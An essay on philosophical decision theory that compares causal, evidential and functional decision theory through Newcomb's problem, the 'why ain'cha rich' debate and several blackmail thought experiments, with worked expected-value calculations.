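One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

One-boxing would still bring in more on average if the predictor were much less accurate than this, as long as she was right more than 50.05% of the time. The ordinary statistics about people that Neal has in mind might be enough for her to predict that well.

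The $799,000 gap has two parts, like the gap between the Donald who pays and the Donald who refuses. One-boxers find the million 80 percentage points more often, which gains them $800,000 on average, but they leave $1,000 behind every time.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? The crudest version of the argument says that a rational act is one with the highest average return. Wells points out that this average is exactly what EDT tells people to maximize, so the argument assumes its conclusion. He gives a better version:

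1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer, on average, than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT doesn't.

Two-boxers accept the first premise and reject the second. Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argued in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" the irrational, since the money is in place before anyone chooses.

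*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a retelling by the philosopher James Joyce that makes the two-boxer's position easier to appreciate. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that on Friday he paid a million dollars into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. Your balance is already fixed, so refusing the bill won't change it.

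Lewis also concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, because no predictor can convincingly promise to reward the choice that EDT condemns. Suppose that EDT condemns two-boxing, and a predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the condemned choice. Two-boxing is then strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same thing happens if EDT condemns one-boxing. So followers of EDT can't be in the two-boxer's position of knowing, when they choose, that the money has gone to people who choose badly. Lewis regretfully called the result a "standoff", in which each side can consistently keep its view.

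Greene objects to the reply, sometimes given by two-boxers, that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. The predictor rewards people she expects to one-box, whatever anyone thinks of one-boxing. Greene thinks defenders of two-boxing should simply accept that rational people end up poorer here.

### Blue eyes and a fair coin

Wells explains the two-boxer's reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but the person who fills them checks only your eye colour and puts in the million if she judges that your eyes are blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes every month and usually makes $1,000. Blue is much richer, but he gives up $1,000 a month for nothing, and Green could never have done better than he did.

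In Bluecomb, blue-eyed people end up richer. If they also happened to favour one-boxing, someone could use their riches to argue for one-boxing, but the argument would obviously be bad. Wells thinks that Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor uses a brain scan and leaves the million for people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have, then one-boxers are richer because they more often get a chance at the million.

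We can sometimes tell who chose well by comparing wealth. In Wells's Coin Toss, a fair coin determines each month whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. Watson and Dudley can each take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Watson always takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month on average, while Dudley always pays and loses $2,000 a month on average. Since both face the same odds, the difference can only come from their choices. Wells concludes that wealth is evidence of rationality only when everyone had an equal opportunity to get it.

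### Where followers of EDT pay not to know

Wells then builds a problem, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which opportunities are equal but CDT and EDT still disagree. A fair coin again puts the cheque or the invoice in the box, and you can again take it for free or pay $3,000. Once the contents are fixed, a predictor forecasts whether you will buy the box, and then sets a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and she expects you to take it for free, she turns the light on.
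- If the box contains the invoice and she expects you to buy it, she turns the light off.
- Otherwise she tosses another fair coin to decide.

You can look at the light for free before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Eva follows EDT, and for simplicity we can assume that the predictor never errs. If the light is on and Eva buys the box, the predictor must have expected her to buy it, and the light would then be on only if the box contained the cheque. If she buys, she is therefore certain to get $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only two in three, so she can expect (2/3 × $6,000) − (1/3 × $4,000), or about $2,667. The same reasoning applies when the light is off.

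| What Eva sees | Expected result given that she buys | Expected result given that she takes it for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So Eva will buy the box whatever she sees, although paying for it doesn't change what's in it. She can work this out in advance. Before looking at the light, she hopes to take the box for free, because that is worth $1,000 on average and buying it is worth −$2,000. She therefore pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a month on average. Casey, who follows CDT, looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 a month. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Wells's figures change slightly but the rankings don't.

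The coin settled the contents before the predictor arrived, so Eva gets the cheque as often as Casey. Wells concludes that Eva is poorer because of her decisions, and gives up EDT. But his example isn't an argument against one-boxing in general, because a follower of FDT would do as well as Casey here. The forecast affects only the light, so a different output from the follower's decision procedure wouldn't change what is in the box.

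A defender of EDT might say that Eva's only trouble is that she can't bind herself to take the box for free after looking. Wells answers that Casey can't bind himself either and still does better, so that inability doesn't explain why she does worse. He also finds it worrying that EDT would advise Eva to follow CDT in this problem if she could. But a similar worry applies to CDT. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz says everyone agrees that if you could choose what kind of decision-maker to be before Newcomb's predictor made her forecast, you should become a one-boxer.

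Arif Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has found a decision problem in which EDT's followers have the same opportunities as CDT's but do worse. Part of his objection is that Eva and Casey don't face the same choice at the first stage, because Eva expects to follow EDT later and Casey expects to follow CDT. He thinks Wells's example could describe any of four problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each, though they usually have better opportunities. He also offers a case of his own in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities as EDT's but do worse.

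Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that this objection would also undermine the original taunt. In Newcomb's problem, Eva expects a full box and Casey an empty one, because they expect to choose differently. Weatherson then describes a game in which the players have the same beliefs when their choices diverge. The player alone sees how a fair coin lands and then calls "Up" or "Down". A demon hears the call and guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would call on heads and on tails. The player's payoffs are as follows.

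| Coin and call | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone calls Up. On tails, a follower of EDT compares the likely outcome of each call. If the player calls Up and the demon expected this, the demon learns nothing from the call and guesses at random, so the player averages 34. If the player calls Down and the demon expected this, the demon guesses tails and the player gets 44. EDT therefore recommends Down. The demon can then infer from the call how the coin landed, so the player gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A version of CDT that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends recommends Up on tails as well, so the demon always has to guess at random and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

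Weatherson doesn't take this as an argument for Gallow's theory. If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, followers of EDT end up richer on average. But that payoff matters only when the coin lands heads, and the two theories disagree only about what to do when it lands tails. So how rich a theory's followers are on average can depend on something irrelevant to the choice in dispute. I think this is a stronger objection to the taunt than Wells's example, because it doesn't require any claim about who had which opportunities. It applies to defenders of EDT, who judge a choice by what they can expect from that point on. Weatherson doesn't extend it to defenders of FDT, who already count the benefits of being the sort of agent who would choose that way.

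### Did the two-boxer have a chance at the million?

Another objection is that two-boxers did have the opportunity to get rich. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) starts from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into debates about free will. Black, a neurosurgeon, wants Jones to vote for Obama. He has put a chip in Jones's brain that detects a pattern without which Jones can't decide to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama for his own reasons. Many philosophers think that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though Black never intervened.

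Ahmed turns this into a Newcomb problem. Jones can press a button marked O, which pays him $1,000, or one marked M, which pays nothing by itself. Jones can't choose M unless a certain pattern occurs, and if the chip detects that pattern, Black arranges for Jones to get $1 million whichever button he presses. The pattern doesn't occur, so Jones presses O and gets $1,000.

Jones could have pressed M, since Black was never going to interfere with his choice of button. But he couldn't have pressed M without getting the million, because Black had ruled out that outcome in the same way he had ruled out a vote for McCain. It seems to follow that Jones could have got the million. If so, he can't excuse his poverty by saying he never had the chance.

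Two-boxers can avoid this objection by defining opportunities differently. On their definition, you have an opportunity to get something only if one of your options would bring it about, with everything your choice doesn't cause held fixed. Since the pattern hadn't appeared, neither button would have brought Jones a million. Ahmed accepts that this is consistent, but by the same definition Jones could have voted for McCain, because Black wasn't stepping in. A two-boxer therefore has to give up the usual description of Frankfurt's example. That seems a fairly small concession for someone who already thinks causal effects are what matter in a decision.

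Ahmed doubts that lacking an opportunity in the causal sense is always a good excuse. He cites a case from MacAskill in which the opaque box contains a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, but only if the predictor expected you to one-box. The transparent box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who also takes the gum. The example shows how appealing one-boxing can be, but a two-boxer will say that the children's fate was settled before anyone chose.

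### Testing the rule instead of the act

Greene agrees with Lewis that the riches of EDT's followers don't vindicate EDT, but Greene's reason is that their success doesn't carry over to similar problems. Suppose both boxes are transparent. You can see whether the million is there, so taking both boxes is better news than taking one, and EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both rules usually find no million. People who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million usually find it there, and they can now object to EDT that its followers end up poorer.

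Wells describes a version in which you can look inside the opaque box for free or pay not to look. His agent, Eva, knows that she would take both boxes after looking and that the predictor would have foreseen this, so with a 90% reliable predictor she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. The people who do best look for free and then one-box anyway. Wells calls their rule the "insane theory" and says they do well only because they so often get very good opportunities. Greene thinks they may be following the better rule.

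Greene argues by analogy with drug trials, in which a researcher varies the treatment, controls for everything else and observes the effect on the disease. Greene proposes to assess decisions by thought experiments with the same design, where the description of the problem determines the results. The assessment then depends largely on what the experimenter varies.

An experiment that varies the act must hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the contents of the boxes. Everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking one, whether or not they can see inside. An experiment that varies the rule has to start while people can still adopt either rule, which may be before the predictor makes a forecast. The forecast is then one of the rule's effects. With a 90% reliable predictor, people whose rule is to one-box whatever they see will average $900,000,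 and people whose rule is to two-box will average $101,000. These averages are the same for opaque and transparent boxes, because the predictor is equally reliable with both.

This method doesn't favor a rule just because its followers happen to do well. Greene considers Susan, who would enjoy smoking and believes that it is correlated with lung cancer only because one medical condition tends to cause both. Neither her choice nor her decision rule gives her the condition, so Greene concludes that she should smoke. The same reasoning should apply to Bluecomb, because changing people's rules wouldn't change their eyes.

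Wells's comparison between Newcomb's problem and Bluecomb is therefore weaker than it looks. If people have the relevant neural property because they have adopted a one-boxing rule, giving someone that rule before the scan would change what the predictor finds. If they are born with the property and it merely inclines them to one-box, adopting the rule would not change the scan result. Greene accepts that when a predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born, the agent's rule can't affect it, so the experiment would test whatever produced the agent.

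Greene also excludes environments that reward or punish people for the theory they follow. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, this doesn't count against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who received a flu treatment wouldn't make the treatment ineffective. Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds only to the choice she expects. Whether we can always draw this distinction matters for cases in which someone punishes people for following a named rule. Greene further assumes that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, so that we don't blame a rule for its followers' mistakes.

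Greene offers a reason to vary the rule, as an experimenter would, when asking what someone ought to do. Lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all stop people from achieving their aims, and Greene thinks it would be odd to add rationality to the list. That is a reason to want a theory of this kind, but it won't persuade someone who agrees with Parfit that rationality can be a disadvantage. Wells would add that we don't praise people for being dealt a good hand.

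There is also no agreed rule that does what Greene wants. Under Edward McClennen's rule, people act on their earlier resolutions, but this doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor when the boxes are already on the table. Under Christopher Meacham's rule, you follow the strategy you would have bound yourself to before getting any evidence, but this raises a problem about how likely you would have thought it that the forecast had already happened. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on causation or time.

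### Wealth held and wealth created

If riches don't show that someone chose rationally, a two-boxer still has to explain how money bears on rational choice in a game about money. Gallow works towards an answer in *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy. Erica has one-boxed and won a million, and Chloe has two-boxed and won a thousand. Chloe reminds Erica of Fred, who played a version with transparent boxes, saw a million and left the thousand behind. Erica also played that version and won less than Fred, but she thinks he chose badly. She says Fred had different evidence from hers and so faced a different choice, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one.

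After several failed attempts, Chloe proposes to judge a choice by the wealth it creates. For two options A and B, this is:

Wealth created by A = Σ P(K | A) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)]

Here each K is a way things outside the chooser's control might be, and V(A, K) is the money A would bring in that case. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000. Chloe compares Erica to an heir who invests a fortune badly but may still be richer than a good investor who started with little.

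Erica asks why they shouldn't just measure how much each person's fortune grows during the game. Chloe imagines that the predictor pays the million into people's bank accounts the day before they choose. One-boxers would then gain nothing during the game, although the game is the same in every respect that matters. Comparing each choice with its alternative gives the same answer in both versions.

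Chloe's view leaves her poorer than Erica in another game. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected you to take Y, and is otherwise empty. People who take X average $10 and would have got $10 more by taking Y. People who take Y get $20 but would have averaged $90 by taking X, so they forgo $70 on average. Chloe's measure therefore favours X, and she averages half as much as Erica, who takes Y. Erica finds this silly. Chloe answers that some situations can leave people poor for being rational.

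This makes the two-boxer's position clearer, but it gives a one-boxer little reason to adopt it. Chloe's formula compares A and B within each K, so a choice gets no credit for making a favourable K more likely. Chloe and Erica still disagree about whether Erica deserves credit for her millions. Erica thinks she does, because her long run is full of millions as a result of her leaving the thousands behind. Chloe replies that the predictor could have made all the forecasts before the first round, so the millions were there already.

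### Why the argument gets stuck

Erica and Chloe could agree that, for a comparison to be fair, the people compared should be in the same circumstances, apart from their decisions and whatever their decisions make a difference to. This explains what goes wrong in Bluecomb, where nobody's decision makes a difference to their eyes.

But the condition doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. If making a difference means causing something, we must hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, and two-boxers do better by $1,000. If it means providing evidence, we can let the contents vary with the choice, and one-boxers do better by $799,000. To decide between these readings, we would already have to know whether causes or evidence should guide choice, which is what CDT and EDT disagree about.

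Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion by asking when two people face the same choice. Ahmed sorts choices by what the chooser knows, while Schwarz sorts them by the relevant facts outside the chooser's control, so for Schwarz someone with a million in the opaque box and someone with an empty one face different choices. Followers of FDT group together even people who can see different amounts of money in front of them. Each way of sorting produces statistics that favour the corresponding rule. Schwarz admits he can't justify his own way of sorting without begging the question, and thinks nobody else can justify theirs either.

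The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the deadlock with a harder case for CDT. A perfect predictor fills three crates according to which one he expects you to take. People who take crate A get a million. Hare and Hedden argue that a follower of CDT will rule out A because B would pay more if the predictor expected A, then rule out B for a similar reason, and end up taking C and getting nothing. But someone who takes C faces three empty crates. If we hold their contents fixed, that person couldn't have done better, so a follower of CDT can make the same reply as before.

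### Who gets credit for the missing threats?

Donald sees Stormy's demand before he chooses, so his situation resembles the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Followers of EDT and CDT both pay her, so followers of EDT can't use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT here. But followers of FDT can use it against both.

Stormy threatens refusers less often than payers. By Wells's test, this is a difference in opportunity, so comparing the two groups' average losses can't show who chooses better. A fair comparison would include only people she has threatened, and among them the payers do better.

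Chloe's measure leads to the same verdict, since a payer under threat loses 10 instead of 100 and so creates 90. But it compares options within a single choice, and would give odd results as a measure of a whole life. With the earlier 90% chance of a threat, payers would create 0.9 × 90 = 81 on average. They would get more credit the more often Stormy threatened them, and someone who was never blackmailed would create nothing.

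Ahmed's argument about Jones doesn't help the refuser. It relied on the claim that Jones couldn't press M without getting the million, and Jones didn't know whether the pattern had appeared. But Donald can refuse a demand he has already received.

On Greene's approach, the rule of refusing gets credit for lowering the chance of a threat. If the experiment starts while Stormy is still assessing people, adopting the rule changes what she does, so the rule gets credit for its better lifetime score. It would get no credit if Stormy chose her victims by something the rule doesn't affect, such as their parents' wealth.

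I think Greene is right that the missing threats are an effect of the rule, since Stormy responds to what people would do, not to something like their eye colour. But to conclude from the rule's success that Donald should refuse, Greene needs the further principle that an act is rational if the most successful rule for that environment recommends it. Following this principle in Newcomb's problem means giving up $1,000. For a refuser whom Stormy threatens by mistake, it can mean accepting ruin to save a dollar.

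## The blackmailer who predicts whether you will pay

Whether a rule of refusing blackmail leaves you better off over a lifetime depends on how often the blackmailer threatens a refuser by mistake. The story of Donald and Stormy doesn't include a figure for this, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more exact case, Mechanical Blackmail, for which we can work out the error rate above which refusing is worse than paying.

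A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it online unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only that payment can stop it. The program sends the victim a letter explaining all this. Because the blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay on receiving the letter. In the basic version, her predictions are always right.

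An ordinary blackmailer who makes a threat in person might back down if the victim refuses, since exposure would hurt them both. Here the blackmailer has used a program to bind herself, so the victim can't hope that she will back down.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had told a similar story about an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has read the agent's source code can predict what it will do. The researcher has written a virus that will crash the market, costing both of them at least $150 million, unless the agent wires over $100 million within a day. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure the agent will pay.

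### With the letter in hand

Suppose the letter has arrived. A follower of CDT takes it as given that the program is running, because nothing she does now can change that. She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

A follower of EDT compares the same two figures. Given the letter, the news that she paid means a loss of $1,000, and the news that she refused means a loss of $1,000,000. If the blackmailer never errs, nobody who holds a letter refuses, so refusing has a probability of zero and its expected value given the letter is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that EDT ignores acts with zero probability, which leaves only paying. Schwarz sees no reason to rank an undefined value below every number. But if the blackmailer has even a tiny chance of error, the expected value of refusing is defined and EDT recommends paying.

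A follower of FDT reasons differently:

1. From the letter, she knows which input her decision procedure has received. She asks what the procedure should return for the input "letter", and leaves aside what it returns for "no letter".
2. She imagines that it returns "pay". The blackmailer has modelled the procedure, so she foresees this and runs the program. The letter comes, and the victim loses $1,000.
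3. She imagines that it returns "refuse". The blackmailer foresees this too and never runs the program. No letter comes, and the victim loses nothing.
4. Losing nothing is better than losing $1,000, so she refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the objection that she is ignoring the letter. They reply that she does respond to it, since without a letter she would have been choosing an output for a different input. But she doesn't hold the letter's arrival fixed while she compares her options.

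They also consider whether she might want to follow CDT for a day, pay, and then go back to FDT. By her own reasoning she wouldn't, because someone who switches to CDT whenever a letter arrives would pay, and the blackmailer would have foreseen that too.

Schwarz, who refereed an earlier version of their paper for a journal, points out that in step 3 the follower of FDT evaluates refusing by imagining a world in which she doesn't refuse anything, because no demand arrives. The step therefore can't describe what would happen if she refused, since it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse. Schwarz recommends that defenders of FDT drop such claims and speak only of what would be the case if FDT returned "refuse" for this problem. This useful correction makes it easier to see how FDT differs from CDT, which evaluates a refusal by what it would bring about. A follower of FDT instead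 considers what sort of world goes with a procedure that refuses.

Before the blackmailer predicts what she will do, a follower of CDT or EDT would pay up to $1,000 to bind herself to refuse. A follower of FDT doesn't need to, because she will refuse anyway.

### How many mistakes are too many?

Against a blackmailer who never errs, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose nothing. To see what happens when she does err, let D be the demand and H the harm from refusing. Let *q* be the chance that a payer receives a threat, and *e* the chance that a refuser receives one by mistake. The lifetime scores are:

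L(pay) = −*q* × D

L(refuse) = −*e* × H

Refusing has the better score when *e* × H is less than *q* × D, which we can rewrite as:

*e* / *q* < D / H

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that payers always receive a threat, so *q* is 1. Refusing is then the better rule if *e* is below D / H, the demand divided by the harm. In Mechanical Blackmail this is $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.1%, so paying is the better rule if the blackmailer sends letters to more than one refuser in a thousand.

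FDT gives the same answer, because its follower compares the two outputs by comparing the two scores. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an error rate of 0.0009, or 0.09%. A refuser then expects to lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which is less than $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses. They add that she would pay if the chance of error were "0.011%", which appears to be a slip for 0.11%. A refuser would expect to lose only $110 at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%, which would make paying the better choice.

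The formula also gives the accuracy a predictor needs for refusing to be better. Suppose she is equally accurate about payers and refusers, and is right with probability *p*. Then *q* is *p* and *e* is 1 − *p*, so refusing is better when *p* is greater than H / (H + D). For Mechanical Blackmail, this threshold is just over 99.9%. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing brought in more on average once the predictor's accuracy exceeded 50.05%. The thresholds differ because a one-boxer gives up a small sum for a better chance of a large one, whereas a refuser risks a large loss to avoid a small one. Someone working from ordinary statistics about people might therefore predict well enough to make one-boxing profitable, but not nearly well enough to make refusing a small demand profitable.

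A larger demand changes this. The researcher with the virus demands $100 million and threatens to cause a loss of $150 million. If we take that as the whole loss, refusing is the better rule as long as the researcher's predictions are right more than 60% of the time. FDT therefore sometimes recommends paying. Its followers refuse demands that are large compared with the harm, and refuse small demands only if the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay.

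### Ten thousand of each

Suppose a blackmailer is considering 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. She sends a letter to every payer and, by mistake, to 9 of the refusers (0.09%).

| | Payers | Refusers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Letters received | 10,000 | 9 |
| Total loss | $10 million | $9 million |
| Average loss per person | $1,000 | $900 |
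| Average loss per person holding a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Refusers do $100 better than payers on average. But among people who hold a letter, a refuser loses $1 million and a payer loses $1,000. If the nine refusers who received letters had paid, they would have lost $9,000 in total instead of $9 million.

The average also combines very unequal losses, since 9,991 of the 10,000 refusers lose nothing and the other nine lose $1,000,000 each. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for utility, so they assume that losing $1,000,000 is exactly a thousand times as bad as losing $1,000. For most people it would be much worse, because they would lose their home and savings. H should then be larger in the formula, and refusing would be worthwhile only if the blackmailer made even fewer mistakes.

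If she sends two more mistaken letters, the refusers' total loss rises to $11 million. Paying is then better both for the group as a whole and for the people holding letters, so the two ways of scoring no longer conflict. They conflict only when the error rate is below 0.1% but above zero, since at zero no refuser gets a letter.

Each refusal also costs the blackmailer $1,000,000. With nine mistaken letters, she collects $10 million from the payers and loses $9 million, for a profit of $1 million. If there were 20,000 refusers and she erred at the same rate, she would send 18 mistaken letters and lose $8 million overall. Unless she could tell payers from refusers more accurately, she would do better to give up blackmail, and the refusers would then have protected the payers too.

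### "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table"

The nine refusers with letters are in much the same position as Parfit's slave when the master demanded the coconut. Their rule has served people like them well, but following it now will ruin them. FDT tells people in this position to refuse because those who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz objects, asking how that could be relevant to someone who has received one, for whom "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

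As in Donald's case, he stipulates that the blackmailer can be wrong and that the victim will never face another blackmailer, and he sets the demand at one dollar.

But lowering the demand also lowers the highest error rate at which FDT recommends refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a follower of FDT refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. At the 0.09% error rate in the table, refusing would cost her $900 on average to save $1, so she would pay. If ruin is ten times as bad, the limit is one in ten million.

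In an October 2022 comment under Schwarz's post, a reader named James made this point and accused Schwarz of a major mistake. James imagined a blackmailer who sometimes threatens people without considering how they will respond. FDT then recommends paying if the demand is small enough, and we can calculate how small if we know how often the blackmailer does this. Suppose the harm is $100,000 and someone who would refuse to pay has a 1% chance of being threatened this way. A follower of FDT would pay any demand below $1,000 and refuse larger ones.

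Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying the dollar, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he needs only one possible case in which FDT recommends refusing a highly but not perfectly reliable blackmailer, and he asked whether James denied that such a case exists. The formula shows that one exists for any demand above zero. James's point still narrows the objection. It is hard to believe that a human blackmailer could avoid threatening even one refuser in a million, so FDT would hardly ever require a real person to accept ruin rather than pay a dollar.

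Someone could avoid this difficulty by stipulating a smaller error rate. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn defends FDT in such a case, which comes from a critic who writes as omnizoid. A blackmailer demands $1 and threatens to publish the victim's most embarrassing secrets. The chance that he will blackmail someone who won't give in is one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Omnizoid thinks it would be crazy not to pay. Heighn values the harm at $1,000,000 and answers that an almost certain loss of $1 is much worse than a one in a googol chance of losing $1,000,000.

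Heighn adds that the description is ambiguous, and that FDT's recommendation depends on how we read it. On one reading, the blackmailer threatens everyone, and only one person in a googol refuses. Refusing then doesn't protect anyone, so a follower of FDT would pay.

The same ambiguity can arise with ordinary numbers. Suppose a blackmailer sends letters to all 10,000 people in a town, nine of whom are refusers. Only 0.09% of his letters go to refusers, which could also be true of a blackmailer who is very good at avoiding them. But every refuser gets a letter, so *e* is 100%. The formula uses the share of refusers who receive letters, which we can't infer from the share of letters that go to refusers.

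The victim's own doubts also matter. Suppose she had thought there was a one in 100,000 chance that the blackmailer would threaten people indiscriminately. Then *e* is at least one in 100,000, however well he predicts when he tries. If the harm is $1,000,000, that is enough for her to pay any demand below $10. In a similar puzzle, a note reports that a predictor has made a one in a trillion trillion mistake, and a reader of Heighn's post points out that the note is much more likely to be false.

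So FDT recommends refusing to pay the dollar only when the victim is almost certain that the blackmailer doesn't make mistakes. Very few refusers would then ever receive a letter, so the rule of refusing would rarely harm those who follow it. As *e* gets smaller, the case for having the rule gets stronger, but following it remains just as bad for a person who does receive a letter.

### Could you be the prediction?

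Some defenders of FDT question whether the person holding the letter can be sure that she has been blackmailed. In May 2020, a reader of Schwarz's post quoted a reply by dxu, a commenter on the LessWrong forum. Schwarz had assumed that the "you" who holds the letter is a real person, but dxu argued that it could also be a hypothetical version of that person, whose behaviour the blackmailer is trying to predict. On this view, your decision determines which one you are. You are almost certainly real if you pay, but if you refuse, you are probably the hypothetical version, and your refusal is the reason the real person never gets a letter.

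Schwarz found this unclear. He is sure that he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he saw what the commenter probably meant, but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice. In his view, the right choice in a situation generally doesn't depend on how the situation came about.

One can take the reply literally if the blackmailer predicts people by running detailed simulations of them, since a victim might then wonder whether she is a simulation. But CDT can be applied under that uncertainty, and it doesn't always recommend refusing. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation, wants only to protect the real person's money, and expects the other to pay. If she is the simulation, refusing will save the real person $1,000. If she is the real person, refusing will cost her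 an extra $999,000. She should therefore pay. If she expected the other to refuse, refusing as the simulation would save the real person $1,000,000, while refusing as the real person would still cost an extra $999,000, so refusing would be narrowly better. So even in the case that suits the reply best, whether she should pay depends on what she already expects herself to do.

Many predictors don't simulate anyone, though. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for one who works from notes on scratch paper, and a victim can't seriously suspect that she exists only in those notes. Heighn's version of the reply doesn't require her to doubt that she exists. It holds that her decision happens twice, first in the blackmailer's head and then in her own. If the result is "refuse", the blackmailer will almost certainly leave her alone. This is close to how Yudkowsky and Soares explain FDT, but it won't persuade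 Schwarz, since the blackmailer has already finished predicting by the time the victim reads the letter.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that refusing to pay after the letter has arrived is an odd conclusion. They consider the objection that a follower of FDT is deluded because she acts as though she could control an abstract function and events in her own past. They answer that CDT has a similar problem in a deterministic world, where a follower of CDT imagines several acts and picks the best, although only one is really possible. A follower of FDT does the same with the possible outputs of a function that can have only one. They argue that if she can't control the function's output, a follower of CDT can't control her own act either.

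Schwarz doesn't accept that CDT requires people to imagine anything impossible. Someone who is considering refusing can imagine a world in which her decision procedure leads her to refuse. If the blackmailer is fallible, that world is possible, and nine of the refusers in the table are in it. The comparison with CDT therefore helps FDT less here than it would if the blackmailer never erred. It also leaves open why the victim should give up her savings to prevent a letter that has already arrived.

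The same reasoning can lead a follower of FDT to comply with requests that other people would turn down. Schwarz and a reader who signed as D worked out an example. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, though she has no claim to it and can't harm him. She explains that before paying him, she worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9, which amused her so much that she gave him $20. If FDT had recommended keeping the money, she would have given him only $10. Fred follows FDT, so he compares being left with $11 and being left with $10, and returns the $9. He already has the $20, just as the blackmail victim already has the letter, but he doesn't treat it as fixed when he decides.

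Fred does end up a dollar better off than he would have with a rule of keeping the money. Similarly, a rule of refusing saves $100 per person in the table. Schwarz admits that his point about the letter isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. But the arithmetic shows that the benefits support refusing only up to the break-even point, above which even someone who cares only about the lifetime score should pay.

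### A letter about termites

In XOR Blackmail, CDT and FDT agree that the victim should refuse, and only EDT recommends paying. "XOR" is a term from logic that means "exactly one of the two". Yudkowsky and Soares present the case like this. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know if it is true. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out, and also predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter. In the letter, the predictor asks for $1,000 and explains that he has sent it only because exactly one of these is true:

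- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she won't pay.

The predictor doesn't threaten her with anything, since he can't put termites in the house or remove them. If he never errs, there are four possibilities:

| | Termites | No termites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She would pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

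A follower of EDT who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. The predictor foresees this and sends her the letter whenever her house is sound.

Her willingness to pay has no effect on how often she gets termites. It only changes when she gets letters. If the chance of termites is *t*, the lifetime scores are:

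L(pay) = −$1,000,000 × *t* − $1,000 × (1 − *t*)

L(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × *t*

The payer does worse by $1,000 × (1 − *t*). Levinstein and Soares put the difference at $1,000 because they count her as paying even when she has termites. That is slightly too much, since she gets no letter in that case and pays nothing. Paying is still worse unless termites are certain.

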